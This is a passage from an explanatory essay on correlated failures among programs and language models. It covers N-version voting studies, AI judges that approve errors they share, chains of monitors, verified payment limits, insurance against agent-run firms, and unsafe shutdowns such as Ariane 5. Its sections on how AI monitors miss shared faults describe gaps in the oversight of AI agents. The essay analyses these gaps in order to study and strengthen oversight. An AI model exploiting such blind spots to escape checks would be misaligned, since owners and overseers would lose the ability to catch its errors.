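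Supporters of voting criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) later repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and got the same main result. They gave the same specification to 69 combinations of programming agent, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests failed together in 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of them used the wrong circle in the same geometric calculation.

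Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173 each. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that program, which a longer entrance test could also have excluded.

### How often language models make the same mistake

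Language models share mistakes in other kinds of work too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did the more accurate models, even those from different companies.

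This directly affects AI judges. A judge might solve each task itself and object only when the other model's answer differs from its own. If the judge is also wrong on 40% of the tasks the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it will approve 24% of the first model's errors. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, and underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong.

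Even if we measure how often each pair of models fails together, we can't work out how often all of them fail at once. For example, with four equally common kinds of fault, three models might miss kinds 1 and 2, kinds 1 and 3, and kinds 2 and 3 respectively. Each model then misses half of the faults and any two miss the same quarter, but no fault escapes all three. If the third model misses kinds 1 and 4 instead, the figures for each model and each pair stay the same, but all three miss kind 1, which is a quarter of all faults.

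In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found a gap of this sort among 67 language models. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on pairs of language models predicted 2.3%. No vote among the 67 could have answered those 17 problems correctly. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

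Models from different brands can still make similar mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success choosing models that structured their answers differently. Groups of five chosen this way gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar ability. Shared mistakes remained common, since this was a reduction of only about a tenth.

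A firm may do better to use its best model alone than to take a vote among several. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 mostly small or older models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. No combination beat the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%.

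But a firm can also use disagreement between models as a warning. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. If a firm acted only when all 15 agreed, it would act on a wrong answer for at most 1.6% of the questions. It would have to set aside every question on which even one model disagreed, which could be a lot.

Knight and Leveson describe two older systems that worked this way. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its wing flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control its signals near Gothenburg, and the system turned the lights red if their outputs differed. Neither system had to identify the correct program, because a safe alternative existed.

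### Who checks the checker?

Every monitor can fail, so each one seems to require another to check it, and so on without end. Adding more AI models doesn't solve this problem. If each monitor misses 10% of faults, and a tenth of those misses have a cause that affects all the monitors, at least 1% of faults will get through however many monitors the firm adds.

Human supervisors also need supervision. A manager needs a director, and the director needs an auditor, who can also make mistakes. Companies end this chain somewhere, and a machine-run firm can too.

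One way to end the chain of monitors checking monitors is with a device simple enough to verify. A program that refuses any payment above a limit needs only a few lines of code, and an engineer can prove that it does so for every possible amount. Nobody can yet prove this of a large language model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the related point that AI reviews of computer code both miss errors and reject correct work when the reviewing model has only a written description to judge by. In a shop, a program can check whether the totals in the agent's accounts and the bank statement match.

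Testing is a poor substitute for proof when failures must be very rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. Even to be 95% confident that the two checkers in the example together miss no more than 0.01% of faults, the firm would have to test them on about 30,000 known faults, with at least one checker catching each fault. Proof has limits too, because a proof about the code that refuses payments doesn't cover a payment system that bypasses that code.

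The chain can also end with the owner, who bears the loss and can close the firm. If a verified limit caps losses at $3,500 a week, an owner who can afford that does not need to watch every payment. This arrangement keeps a person in charge, though that person may need to spend only an hour a week supervising the firm.

An insurer can take over some of the owner's risk. *How Fast Can an Agent-Run Company Grow?* (Zinner, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose agents connect online shops to accounting software, and which promises to pay for correcting any mistakes. Munich Re already insures promises about how AI systems perform. An insurer has a financial reason to ask how often an agent fails, and can charge more or refuse cover if the answer is unsatisfactory.

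Shared mistakes are a problem for insurers as well. In Zinner's story, the agents copy a faulty example that records sales tax as revenue. Their tests come from the same example, so they pass and the error spreads to several customers. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in a year. It expects to pay $100,000 a year on average. If the claims are independent, the chance of five or more claims in a year is about 0.3%. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, the average is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $10 million at once. It would have to know which models its customers use, and might need to limit how many rely on any one of them.

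### Wrong targets and unsafe stops

None of these devices can detect that the firm is pursuing the wrong aim. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a group of models, however large, judges work against a specification it didn't write and can't question. When an instruction is unclear, checkers may disagree about it, which shows that it needs rewriting. In the Ron experiment, for example, some of the failures came from an ambiguous rule about angles. If an instruction is clear but wrong, however, every checker can correctly report that the work follows it.

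Most of the devices also assume that stopping is safe, which was false for the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Its two guidance computers ran the same software, and both failed on a number too large for the space the program had reserved for it. Each shut down, as its specification required, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The investigators found that the calculation that produced the number served no purpose after lift-off, so the rocket would have been safer if the computers had ignored the error. The designers had prepared for one computer to break at random, but not for both to fail for the same reason.

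A business can reduce this problem by choosing a safe response for each activity in advance. If its software fails, the shop might stop buying advertisements, keep its prices unchanged and continue to pay wages. But for some activities, no single response is always safe. Suppose an automated firm delivers insulin, and one of two sensors indicates that a batch has become too warm. Sending the batch could give patients medicine that doesn't work, while holding it back could leave them with none. If the van leaves in six hours, a pharmacist has time to test a sample or find another supplier, but if the firm had to decide within a second, the pharmacist could help only by having set the rule beforehand.
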